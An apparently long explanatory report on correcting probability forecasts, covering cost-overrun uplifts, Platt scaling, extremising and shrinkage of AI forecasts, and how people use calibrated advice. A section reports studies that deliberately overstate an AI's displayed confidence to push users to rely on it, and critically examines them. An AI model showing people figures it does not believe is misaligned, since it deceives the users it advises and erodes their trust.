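The simplest useful evidence is a separate record of each project's base estimate, uplift and approved budget. If promoters lower their estimates in response to uplifts, overruns against the base estimate should rise after the rule takes effect, even if overruns against the budget fall. Park couldn't check this because UK government bodies had kept project records for only about six years, so records from before 2003 were gone.

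The published figures are only weak evidence that promoters lowered their estimates. The 2004 class, mostly UK roads, had a median overrun of 15% and an 80th percentile of 32%, while the UK roads in the 2020 data had 18% and 37%. Lower estimates would increase overruns, but the increase here is small, the two classes contain different projects, and the later one mixes roads approved before and after the rule. Splitting the later data by approval date would be a better test, and Oxford Global Projects may already have what it needs to do this.

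According to Park, the British rule applied to Department for Transport projects costing more than £5 million. Projects just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their results would be good evidence of the rule's effect. An unusual number of projects priced just under £5 million would suggest that promoters were avoiding the uplift.

Neither comparison would show whether officials chose better projects. To judge that, researchers need to know the projects' eventual benefits as well as their costs, and what happened to rejected proposals. A ministry could test this by funding a random selection of the schemes that pass on their original forecasts but fail once those forecasts are corrected. The correction would be justified if most of these schemes turned out to be worth less than they cost, but it would be costing the public money if most turned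 out well, as in the hydropower study. Small road schemes would suit this test best because they finish within a few years and a mistake costs little.

Researchers could get a quicker but less realistic answer by giving funding panels disguised proposals for finished projects. They would randomly assign half the panels to see corrected estimates and half to see the originals, then compare the actual net benefits of the projects each group chose. They could include schemes from the same class to test whether the panels can still pick out the good ones, and proposals written by people who knew the uplift in advance to measure how much of the gain remains when promoters respond to it.

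## Whether correction makes AI probabilities more accurate

An AI system can forecast thousands of events that resolve within weeks, so researchers can test a correction to its probabilities much faster than a ministry can test an uplift. In the tests so far, the same correction has made one system more accurate and another less accurate. Each correction suits a different kind of error, so a supplier has to know which kind its system makes before choosing one.

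### Three formulas

Most corrections use odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 70% chance means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: 0.85 for 70%, 0 for 50% and −0.85 for 30%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an analyst can add to a forecast's log-odds or multiply them without getting a probability below 0% or above 100%.

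Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

log-odds(q) = a × log-odds(p) + b

Here p is the raw forecast and q is the corrected one. The shift b raises or lowers every forecast. If b is zero, forecasts move away from 50% when the slope a is above 1, and toward 50% when it is between 0 and 1. An analyst normally chooses the a and b that best fit past forecasts and their outcomes. Extremising uses a slope above 1 and no shift. With a slope of √3, about 1.73, the log-odds of the 70% forecast rise from 0.85 to 1.47, so the corrected forecast is 81%.

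Shrinkage moves the forecast part of the way toward a base rate r:

log-odds(q) = (1 − w) × log-odds(p) + w × log-odds(r)

The weight w is the share of the distance to the base rate that the forecast moves. On the log-odds scale, moving a 70% forecast halfway toward a 30% base rate gives log-odds of 0, or 50%. Averaging the two probabilities directly also gives 50%, but the methods diverge when a base rate is extreme. Halfway between a 90% forecast and a 1% base rate is 45.5% on the probability scale and 23% on the log-odds scale.

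Shrinkage is a special case of Platt scaling, with a equal to 1 − w and b equal to w times the log-odds of the base rate. A fitted Platt curve will therefore shrink forecasts toward a base rate without a separate shrinkage step, if the past outcomes support it.

The third formula adjusts a forecast when the base rate has changed:

odds(q) = odds(p) × odds(new base rate) / odds(old base rate)

The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the evidence by the strength of the evidence. If only the base rate has changed, the analyst replaces the old starting odds with the new ones and keeps the strength of the evidence the same. Suppose developers trained the rail aid on cases half of which succeeded, as Igoe and colleagues did with their biology models. The old starting odds are 1, and the new ones, for a 30% base rate, are 0.43. The aid's 70% estimate equals odds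 of 2.33, and multiplying those by 0.43 gives odds of 1, or 50%.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use a similar step on language models in *BASIL*. They correct the probability a model gives before it receives the evidence, then use a ratio of odds to apply the change to its later probability. They found that this calibration made the models' probabilities more consistent with Bayes' rule, which is a weaker result than making them more accurate.

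The adjustment works only if the supplier knows the base rate the model started from. Nobody knows what that rate is when a general-purpose model makes estimates about railways. If the model already starts from railways' poor record, the adjustment counts that record twice.

For a raw forecast of 70%, shrinkage and the changed base rate happen to give the same answer. For other forecasts, they don't.

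| Raw forecast | Extremised (a = √3) | Shrunk halfway to 30% | Base rate changed from 50% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 30% | 19% | 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 33% | 35% | 22% |
| 70% | 81% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98% | 66% | 79% |

Extremising moves forecasts away from 50%, and shrinkage moves them toward the base rate, so the two corrections don't always conflict. If the base rate is 30%, both lower a 40% forecast, because 40% lies between the base rate and 50%, but they move forecasts of 10% and 70% in opposite directions. If an aid simply repeated the base rate, extremising would change its forecast from 30% to 19%, even though 30% was right.

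An overoptimistic aid usually needs its probabilities shifted down. In the earlier example of 300 rail schemes, the aid gave weak schemes a 40% chance of success when 10% succeeded, and strong schemes 90% when 70% succeeded. A Platt curve with a slope of 1.17 and a shift of −1.72 corrects both figures exactly and cuts the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.130. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the downward shift. Shrinking halfway toward the base rate on the log-odds scale cuts the score only to about 0.172, because it also moves the probabilities for weak and strong schemes closer together.

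A correction improves the expected Brier score only if the observed frequency is nearer to the corrected probability than to the raw one. Lowering a 70% forecast to 50% therefore helps if fewer than 60% of such events happen, and raising it to 81% helps if more than about 76% do. Between those two frequencies, either correction makes the forecast worse.

### A system that was too cautious

The best-known case for pushing AI probabilities away from 50% comes from Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. *AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025, describes a system in which ten agents built on OpenAI's o3 model each search the news and forecast the same event separately. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step moves the resulting probability further from 50%.

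The developers found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, and suggested that training on human feedback is the likely cause. Changing the prompt did little to fix this. The developers tested several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no forecasting questions.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None (average of ten forecasts) | 0.1140 |
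| Extremising with a fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other questions in the set | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted on an older question set | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on the older set | 0.1134 |

The fixed slope cut the score by 5.6%. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible step function instead of a smooth curve, barely improved the score when the developers fitted it on older questions.

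Part of the 5.6% reduction may be due to the supervising agent. The developers also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, and the supervisor alone had already lowered the score to 0.1125. Measured from there, the correction reduced the score by about 4%.

Two of the developers' examples of excessive caution show why the reference point matters. In one, the model estimated the chance that a swimming world record would survive another month. The record had stood for 14 years, which implied a chance above 99%, but the model lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for the unexpected. Extremising would raise the 97% to 99.8%, and shrinking toward the base rate would also raise it.

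In the other, the model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would gain over a month, and it did. The model had calculated that the index rises in about 61% of months, so 60% was almost exactly the base rate, though the developers present it as a hedge. Extremising would raise the forecast to 67%, which would be justified only if the model had evidence that this month was better than most.

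Extremising also improved the combined forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The developers found that the best slope for them was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. Training on human feedback can't explain the superforecasters' result, so some of the caution probably comes from averaging. Each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, and the average keeps that caution even though the group as a whole knows more.

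### The same correction a year later

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan and colleagues, some of whom work at the same laboratory, tested the √3 extremising correction on a newer system, GPT-5.1 with a search tool. This time, the correction made forecasts slightly worse on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026.

| Method | Brier score | Change |
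|---|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 0.1517 | |
| Extremising with a slope of √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
| Shrinkage toward related questions | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
| The same, with more shrinkage for less stable forecasts | 0.1492 | −1.6% |
| Shrinkage toward related questions, on the log-odds scale | 0.1552 | +2.3% |
| Shrinkage toward zero | 0.1498 | −1.2% |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 0.1375 | −9.3% |

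The two studies are compatible because they differ in the model, search tool, questions and period. The later study also extremised a single forecast for each question, while the earlier system extremised a combination of ten. The √3 slope comes from theoretical work on combining several experts. A single forecast has more random error than a combination, and there is less reason to expect it to be too cautious. The later study's prompt also included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. Extremising the later study's ten-forecast averages would help separate these explanations.

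Averaging repeated runs is a strong alternative to any correction formula. It needs no past outcomes, and in the later study it improved accuracy at least four times as much as any form of shrinkage. Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If one run gives 90% and another 50%, their average of 70% scores better than the mean of their two scores, whatever the outcome. Averaging ten runs takes ten times the computing, though in the earlier study most of the gain came from the first five.

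The best method in the table used Qwen3.6, a small open model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise the forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote several related questions about the opposite outcome, a full set of alternatives, and stricter or looser versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and the trained Qwen3.6 then revised each probability using all of GPT-5.1's probabilities and reasoning.

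The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the raw forecasts typically missed by about 22 percentage points. The trained model reduced this to about 7. An official can run a simple version of this check by also asking the aid for the chance that the rail scheme goes over budget. If the aid gives 50% after giving a 70% chance of staying within budget, the total is 120%, and there is no point in choosing between 70% and 81% until someone finds out why.

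Most of the gain in accuracy came from giving the model the reasoning behind the probabilities. When it received only the questions and probabilities, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A formula that uses only the probability gives the same result for a carefully reasoned 70% and a careless one. The model's Brier score was not statistically significantly better than that of simple averaging, although its forecasts were much more consistent.

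### Tests of a pull toward the base rate

The shrinkage results in that study provide little evidence about base rates, because forecasts were shrunk toward the average forecast for a group of related questions. For the rail scheme, a group might include "finishes on budget", "goes over budget" and "goes over by more than 20%". Unlike a historical base rate, which comes from outcomes, their average depends on which questions someone chose to write. For example, consistent forecasts for a question and its opposite always average 50%.

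Shrinkage toward zero is closer to a test of base rates. It lowers every probability by the same proportion, which moves forecasts in the right direction if most of the events are rarer than the model predicts. It cut the Brier score by 1.2%, so the raw forecasts were probably a little too high overall.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, set out a better-founded rule for how far to move. The system makes K forecasts of the same event, and the rule keeps this share of the distance between their average and the base rate:

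α = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the repeated forecasts, and τ² measures how far the right answer typically lies from the base rate, both in log-odds. Suppose five forecasts average 70%, the base rate is 30% and τ² is 1. If the forecasts largely agree, with a σ² of 1, then α is 0.83 and the corrected probability is 64%. If they disagree widely, with a σ² of 5, then α is 0.5 and the corrected probability is 50%.

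When Murphy tuned the amount of shrinkage on 400 ForecastBench questions, the best setting was no shrinkage. This result is not decisive, because the main text gives the target of the shrinkage as 50%, while an appendix gives it as the base rate or market price. But it fits another finding from the same work, that giving the agent the base rate in its prompt made almost no difference. The agent could search for better information, so the average of past cases was less useful to it.

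Base rates are still hard for AI forecasters to beat. On questions from databases, such as whether a share price would rise or a conflict would worsen, always answering the base rate for that type of question scored about 0.174, while Murphy's full system scored 0.139. None of the three competing AI systems did significantly better overall than a baseline that used only these base rates and, on other questions, market prices.

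The same data show why it is risky to correct every forecast toward one pooled rate. Swimming world records survived in 99% of the questions about them, while tenfold jumps in conflict almost never happened, so a rate halfway between the two would be wrong for both kinds of question.

### When correction flattens the forecasts

A fitted correction can leave an aid well calibrated but nearly useless for comparing cases. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, report that several common correction methods compressed a model's varied confidence figures into a narrow range near the base rate.

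The models rated texts for qualities such as politeness and gave a probability that each rating was close to the human one. This differs from forecasting events, but the statistical problem is the same. The models were badly overconfident. Platt scaling, fitted on 1,000 examples for each quality, cut the average gap between GPT-5-mini's confidence and its accuracy from 53 percentage points to 3, and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157.

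Wang and colleagues call the squeezing a collapse and prefer temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope and so can move forecasts only toward or away from 50%. But in their own results for GPT-5-mini, temperature scaling did worse than Platt scaling on both measures, with a gap of 26 points and a Brier score of 0.249. Its Brier scores for the other models were also close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Temperature scaling had probably flattened the forecasts too, but around 50%, which was the wrong number. If a model claims 80% confidence and is right 20% of the time, temperature scaling can lower its forecast to 50% at best, because reaching 20% requires a shift.

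Flattening is often the right response to forecasts that contain little information. Suppose an aid gives rail schemes a 40% to 90% chance of success, but only 30% succeed at every forecast level. The best Platt curve then has a slope of zero and turns every forecast into 30%. This loses no information, because the differences between the raw forecasts were noise. The buyer can now see that the aid is no better than a table of past projects.

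If the slope is small but positive, the curve keeps the cases in the same order, so the aid can still rank them. But rounding to whole numbers can hide that order from users, since corrected forecasts of 29.6% and 30.4% both appear as 30%. A supplier can avoid this by also showing the rank, such as "in the top tenth of comparable schemes", if the record shows that the ranking predicts outcomes.

### Separate corrections for separate kinds of question

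A single correction curve doesn't work well when an aid is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Murphy found that the same system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on weather questions from the economic database DBnomics. Extremising, which moves probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, would improve the weather forecasts but make the Polymarket forecasts worse.

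Murphy's solution adds an offset for each source of questions to the Platt formula:

log-odds(q) = a × log-odds(p) + b + δ

All sources share the slope a and the shift b, but each has its own offset δ. The fitting procedure penalises large offsets, so a source with few outcomes stays close to the shared curve. For a transport ministry, the sources could be roads, railways and IT projects. A railway offset of −0.85 would lower a 70% forecast to 50%, while an IT offset of zero would leave it unchanged.

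An offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it can correct general optimism or pessimism. It can't correct overconfidence, where the high forecasts are too high and the low ones too low. Correcting overconfidence requires a separate slope for each source, which takes more outcomes to estimate. In Murphy's tests, the offsets produced small gains with the model Kimi K2.5 but no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

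Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied how far a language model's answer should change an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. A base rate is a simple forecast of this kind, so their method can also measure how far an AI forecast should move toward a base rate.

They start from the outside forecast g and move it toward the model's forecast f by a share λ of the difference:

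h = g + λ × (f − g)

The best λ depends on whether the model's disagreements with the outside forecast predict that forecast's errors. To find it, the analyst multiplies the disagreement (f − g) by the error (g minus the outcome) for each past case, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best λ is the negative of the average product, divided by the average squared disagreement. If events happen more often than the outside forecast predicted when the model gives a higher probability, λ is positive. If the disagreements are unrelated to the errors, λ is zero and the analyst should ignore the model.

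For the 300 rail schemes, with the 30% base rate as the outside forecast, the best λ is 0.53, so the halfway rule was close to the best possible mixture. With a different record, it could be far from the best.

Combining a model's forecast with an outside forecast can improve accuracy even if the model is the worse forecaster. Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models on 4,974 questions from nine sources, without giving the models search tools or the outside forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 25% higher (worse) than that of the calibrated outside forecasts. Combining the models with the outside forecasts still lowered the Brier score by 3.4%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732. Stronger models with search tools would probably warrant more weight in the combination.

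Fitting the weights separately for each source accounted for less than half of that gain. The models helped on Manifold, a smaller prediction market, and on INFER, a crowd-forecasting site, but made no clear difference on Polymarket. They received an average weight of 0.20 on the questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 on those with the most. The price in a heavily traded market probably already reflects most of the information a language model has. A base rate for railways contains nothing about the particular scheme, so a good aid should have much more to add to it than to such a price.

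Combining a model's forecast with an outside forecast helped about half as much when the researchers showed the model the outside forecast first. A supplier who plans to mix an aid's forecast with a base rate should therefore collect the forecast before putting the base rate in the prompt.

### AI forecasters, experts and markets

A crude correction can do more harm when the raw forecasts are more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* makes the most direct comparison with experts. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the public scored 0.1451. The superforecasters' score is for the median forecast of a group that averaged eight people, which is a higher standard than a typical individual expert.

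Extremising moved the system ahead of the superforecasters, whose score was slightly better than its uncorrected 0.1125. A fair comparison should correct both sides, and the developers also extremised the superforecasters' forecasts. Their system stayed ahead even when they chose the slope that suited the superforecasters best.

Markets were harder to beat. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.1258 and market prices scored 0.1106 (lower is better). A mixture that gave the market two-thirds of the weight scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that market prices didn't.

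The comparison with superforecasters is a year old and used o3, which newer models have overtaken. By November 2026, Yuan and colleagues were describing AI forecasting systems as competitive with experts, though they did not run a new comparison with people. All these results concern events that resolve within weeks or months, so they don't show that an AI system can match an experienced engineer's forecasts for a railway that will take ten years to build.

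### When a pull toward the base rate helps

An aid's past forecasts show which correction it needs. An analyst groups them by probability, such as those near 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and compares each group's probability with how often the events happened.

| Pattern in the record | Suitable correction |
|---|---|
| Events happen less often than forecast in every group | Shift all forecasts down |
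| High forecasts are too high and low forecasts too low | Shrink toward the base rate |
| High forecasts are too low and low forecasts too high | Extremise |
| Events happen equally often in every group | Show the base rate |
| Frequencies match the forecasts | None |

Correcting toward the base rate is most likely to help when an aid gives confident answers based on little evidence about the case. Forecasts based only on a promoter's summary are obvious candidates, as are forecasts that vary widely across repeated runs. The correction also requires a reference class that resembles the case.

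Correction toward the base rate makes an aid's probabilities less accurate when the aid is already too cautious, as the o3 system was, or has already looked up the base rate and allowed for it. The same is true when the aid has good evidence that the case is unusual, such as a completed design and firm prices.

A supplier with no record of the aid's past accuracy can't tell which of these situations applies. Averaging several runs is then the safest improvement, because it doesn't require knowing which way the aid errs. The supplier can show the base rate beside the average and wait for outcomes before adjusting the average.

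### How long a correction lasts

A correction is based on one system's errors on one kind of question over one period. In *AIA Forecaster*, Platt scaling lowered the score by 0.0069 when the developers fitted it on the same question set, and by 0.0036 when they fitted it on an older one. With the same forecasting system, fitting on the older questions gave about half the benefit.

A fixed slope avoids that problem only until the system changes. The slope of √3 that helped the o3 system did not help GPT-5.1 a year later. Murphy similarly found gains with one model but not another. A supplier should therefore treat the old correction as untested after changing the model, the prompt, the search tool or the type of case.

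None of these studies measured how quickly a correction becomes less effective while the system stays the same, so there is no good evidence for updating it at any fixed interval. Tiwari and colleagues updated theirs as outcomes arrived, using only outcomes known at the time of each forecast. Their system left the outside forecast unchanged until it had 150 outcomes. For a source with n outcomes, it gave that source's own estimate a weight of n/(n + 50) and the general estimate the rest. An estimate based on 10 railway outcomes would get a weight of one-sixth, and one based on 200 would get four-fifths. On later questions that the researchers had set aside, the gain was about the same size as before, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

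Checks are better timed by the number of new outcomes than by the calendar. With 80 outcomes for forecasts near 70%, the margin of error on the observed frequency is about 10 percentage points, so a monthly check is useful for an aid that gets 80 such outcomes a month. Refitting the correction after every few outcomes would mostly fit it to random variation.

For railways, the supplier will replace the model several times before the first scheme finishes, so a correction based on final costs would always apply to an obsolete model. The supplier could also test the aid on earlier events, such as whether the lowest bid will exceed the estimate or whether the design will be ready on time. Within a year or two, the results would show whether the current model's forecasts are too optimistic, although its forecasts of final cost might not be equally optimistic.

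Testing a new model on old cases is faster, but the answers can leak through its searches as well as its training data. *AIA Forecaster* reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b at first appeared to beat every other model on the paper's market questions. It later found that 17% of the model's news searches had revealed information about the outcome, which affected more than half of the questions.

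### The test a deployer should run

Before an organisation puts a correction into use, it should test it on its own cases.

1. Save the raw forecasts, and write down the corrections to compare before looking at the results. Include no correction, the base rate alone, an average of several runs, a shift, shrinkage toward the base rate and Platt scaling.
2. Go through the cases in date order. Fit each correction only on outcomes that were known when the aid made the next forecast.
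3. Keep forecasts about the same event together. If one forecast of a scheme helps to fit the correction and another helps to test it, the correction will look better than it is.
4. Compare the methods on the same cases. In Murphy's data, differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores and differences between methods less than 3%, so an easier set of questions could hide a worse method.
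5. Check each important type of case separately, and count how many decisions would change.

Suppose a deployer has 400 forecasts near 70% and wants to know whether to lower them to 50%. If 200 of the events happened, the correction improves the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, with a margin of error of about 0.02 on the improvement, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If 260 happened, as in the earlier log, the same correction worsens the score from 0.23 to 0.25, and the deployer should reject it. Lowering the forecasts to 65%, the observed rate, would improve the score by only 0.0025, and the deployer would need many more cases to confirm that gain.

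The deployer should adopt a correction only if the corrected forecast is more accurate than both the raw forecast and the base rate by more than the margin of error. If the base rate is as accurate as the corrected forecast, the deployer can use the base rate and save the money it would spend on the aid. If the raw forecast is as accurate as the corrected one, the deployer should leave it alone and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

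## How users respond to corrected probabilities

A correction can make the displayed figure more accurate without improving the decision, because officials choose how much weight to give it. Some researchers conclude that suppliers should judge a display by the accuracy of the user's final decision. If officials habitually discount an aid, an overconfident figure might leave them with a more accurate belief than an accurate figure would.

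### The case for overstating confidence

This view goes back to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). The researchers gave members of the public four tasks: dating a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing a person's income level from census details. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their marker. The answer attributed to the AI was actually the average of earlier participants' answers.

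People relied too little on this advice. For the paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time. Participants were right 64% of the time on their own and 76% after seeing the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to model when people change their answers and by how much. They then applied Platt scaling to the advice's confidence and searched for the slope and shift that would produce the most accurate final answers.

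Confidence here means the probability of whichever answer the advice favours, so a positive shift makes the advice look more certain without changing its answer. With a shift of 1, the displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The best rule had a large shift, which made even low-confidence advice look fairly certain.

In a new experiment with 200 Americans, 50 for each task, the overstated advice improved final accuracy on nearly every task. Among 100 British participants, the advice raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 points on the cities task. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

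The advice in these tasks was more accurate than the people receiving it, and the gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. Its original confidence may also have been too low, as is often the case when several people's forecasts are averaged. That confidence differed from the advice's actual accuracy by about 7 points on average, so some of the "overstatement" may have been an ordinary correction. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead users and say the method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

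Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tried to cancel this tendency by making calibrated forecasts more extreme. With their settings, a calibrated 70% appears as about 85%, and 30% as about 26%.

In one study, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibration alone reduced the model's average error in stated confidence from 9 points to 1 in the rain task, but hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. Adding exaggeration to the calibrated forecasts made people follow them significantly more closely. People reported about the same trust in the model with every display based on real forecasts. The study did not measure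 whether following the forecasts more closely led to better decisions.

### When miscalibrated confidence does harm

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of what Vodrahalli and colleagues found. In the study, 126 people identified cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the rest. Participants did 10 practice tasks and then 30 test tasks, answering each before seeing the AI's answer.

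Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the miscalibration. Most thought the stated confidence was about right. The three groups trusted the AI equally.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and which practice answers were right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their final answers were hardly any better.

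| AI's average stated confidence | Advice adopted, users not told | Advice adopted, users told | Accuracy gain, users not told | Accuracy gain, users told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People who learned that their AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. They rated its answers as less accurate, although its accuracy was still 70%. The warning may have encouraged this, because its example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one. A supplier who tells users about an error should therefore also tell them its size.

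The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. People in the city task were right about 65% of the time without help, so the AI was only slightly more accurate than they were. When they followed it more often, they adopted many of its wrong answers along with the right ones. Overstating an aid's confidence is more likely to help when the aid is far more accurate than its users and they rely on it too little.

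The underconfident display matters just as much for correcting toward base rates, because a supplier who lowers a calibrated aid's confidence as a precaution makes the aid underconfident. In the city task, understating confidence by 10 points cut the AI's benefit almost in half.

### What happens once users learn the rule

Users can learn to correct for a consistent distortion if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. Participants saw the correct answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident one, it rose from 62% to 88%, about the same as with a calibrated one.

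Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the formula for Platt scaling, in which people mentally shift and stretch the stated confidence and change both adjustments as they see outcomes. People learned less well when higher confidence meant lower accuracy, and 44% of the participants in that condition never learned the pattern. The task was also unusually easy to learn, since someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. Officials who wait years for outcomes get far less help from experience.

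A rail example shows how learning changes the best display. Suppose the optimistic aid gives a strong scheme a 90% chance of finishing on budget, when 70% of such schemes do. The official has no view of their own, so they start at 50%. They give any AI forecast half the weight it deserves, so they move halfway from 50% to the displayed figure on the log-odds scale.

| Display | Figure shown | Belief at first | Belief once the official knows how the figure was made | Belief after many outcomes |
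|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Overstated | 84% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

At first, the official's belief is most accurate when the aid shows the overstated figure. Even the raw figure leads to a more accurate belief than the corrected one, because the aid's upward bias happens to offset most of the official's discounting.

Now suppose the official learns that the supplier turns 70% into 84%, but still discounts AI advice. They convert the 84% back to 70%, give it half weight and end up at 60%, just as they would have if the supplier had shown them 70%. Because they now know that the supplier displays numbers it doesn't believe, they may also discount the next one more heavily.

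An official can learn from outcomes to stop discounting the aid. If the corrected figure is 70% and the official believes 60%, they will see more schemes succeed than they expected, give the aid more weight, and eventually believe 70%. An official who sees a distorted figure of 84% also ends up at 70%, so the distortion no longer has any benefit.

The best overstatement also differs between officials. An official who starts from the 30% base rate would need to see 93% to end up at 70%. One who gives the aid full weight needs to see 70%, and would end up at 84% if shown the display designed for a sceptic. The supplier would have to know each user's starting belief and habits, and notice when they change.

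Some displays also affect how people judge without the aid. In the experiment by Hegeman and colleagues, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

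When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error, a component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. Their own estimates became less extreme, while their accuracy improved about as much as everyone else's. Half the cells were blasts, so the cautious probabilities were in effect closer to the base rate. This result is some support for showing cautious probabilities in training, where the aim is to improve the user's own judgement. It is little evidence about which probabilities to show during a real decision, because the novices were tested without the AI.

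### Calibrated coarsening

A supplier can account for users' biases without showing a false number. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose showing users only whether the forecast is above or below a carefully chosen threshold, which the users know.

Less information can lead to better decisions when people underuse the full information. With the payoffs used earlier, the official should fund any rail scheme with more than a 45% chance of finishing on budget. Suppose they start from the 30% base rate and give the aid half weight. If they see exact, accurate probabilities, they will wrongly turn down every scheme with a chance between 45% and 61%.

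Suppose the display instead reads "above 45%", and the schemes in that group average 70%. The official raises their estimate halfway from 30% to 70%, reaches 50% and funds every scheme in the group. Their estimate for a particular scheme may be too high or too low, but they make the decision the forecast supports. Every message is true, and the display still works if the official knows the rule behind it.

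Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that if the designer knows what the user already believes, a two-way split can always improve on full disclosure to a biased user. Designers rarely know the user's beliefs. Under some conditions, a good approximation is to put the threshold at the point where someone who had only the AI's forecast would change their decision.

To test the idea, 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience each judged 50 real past loan applications, ten with each display. They earned a bonus for every correct decision. Correct approvals and correct rejections earned the same amount, so the best threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment.

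| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI forecast | 68% |
| Exact probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Specialists scored 4 points higher with the 50% threshold than with the exact probability, and decided about three seconds faster. The exact probability was not significantly better than no forecast. The other two thresholds did no better than the exact probability, so simplifying the display helps only if the threshold suits the decision. Even with the best display, the specialists scored well below the 82% they would have achieved by always following the AI.

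The setting favoured coarsening because the AI had all the information in the application, and the specialists' own judgement added nothing to its forecast. A transport official, however, may know that the contractor is in financial trouble. To weigh that against the forecast, they need to know whether the aid's figure is 46% or 95%. A supplier could show the simple message first and let officials click to see the exact figure, though some would then go back to discounting it.

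Coarsening doesn't replace a correction either. Dreyfuss and Hoong converted the model's scores into probabilities that accounted for the overall repayment rate before applying any threshold. If an optimistic aid gives a 60% chance of success to a scheme whose actual chance is 40%, an uncorrected display will place the scheme above the 45% threshold when it should be below.

The evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied people checking facts online. These participants also responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. But according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, coarsening did not help in that study. In *Paternalistic Information Design*, Braghieri (2026) shows in theory that a well-designed display can sometimes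 remove the effect of biased reasoning without losing any value. However, bias is hardest to mitigate in the decisions where the information would be most valuable to an unbiased person.

### Whether users can combine a forecast with a base rate

Users who see a raw forecast beside a base rate must combine the two themselves, and people often do this badly. In a standard example, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but many people, including doctors, estimate close to 80%. Giving too little weight to how common an outcome is in this way is called base rate neglect.

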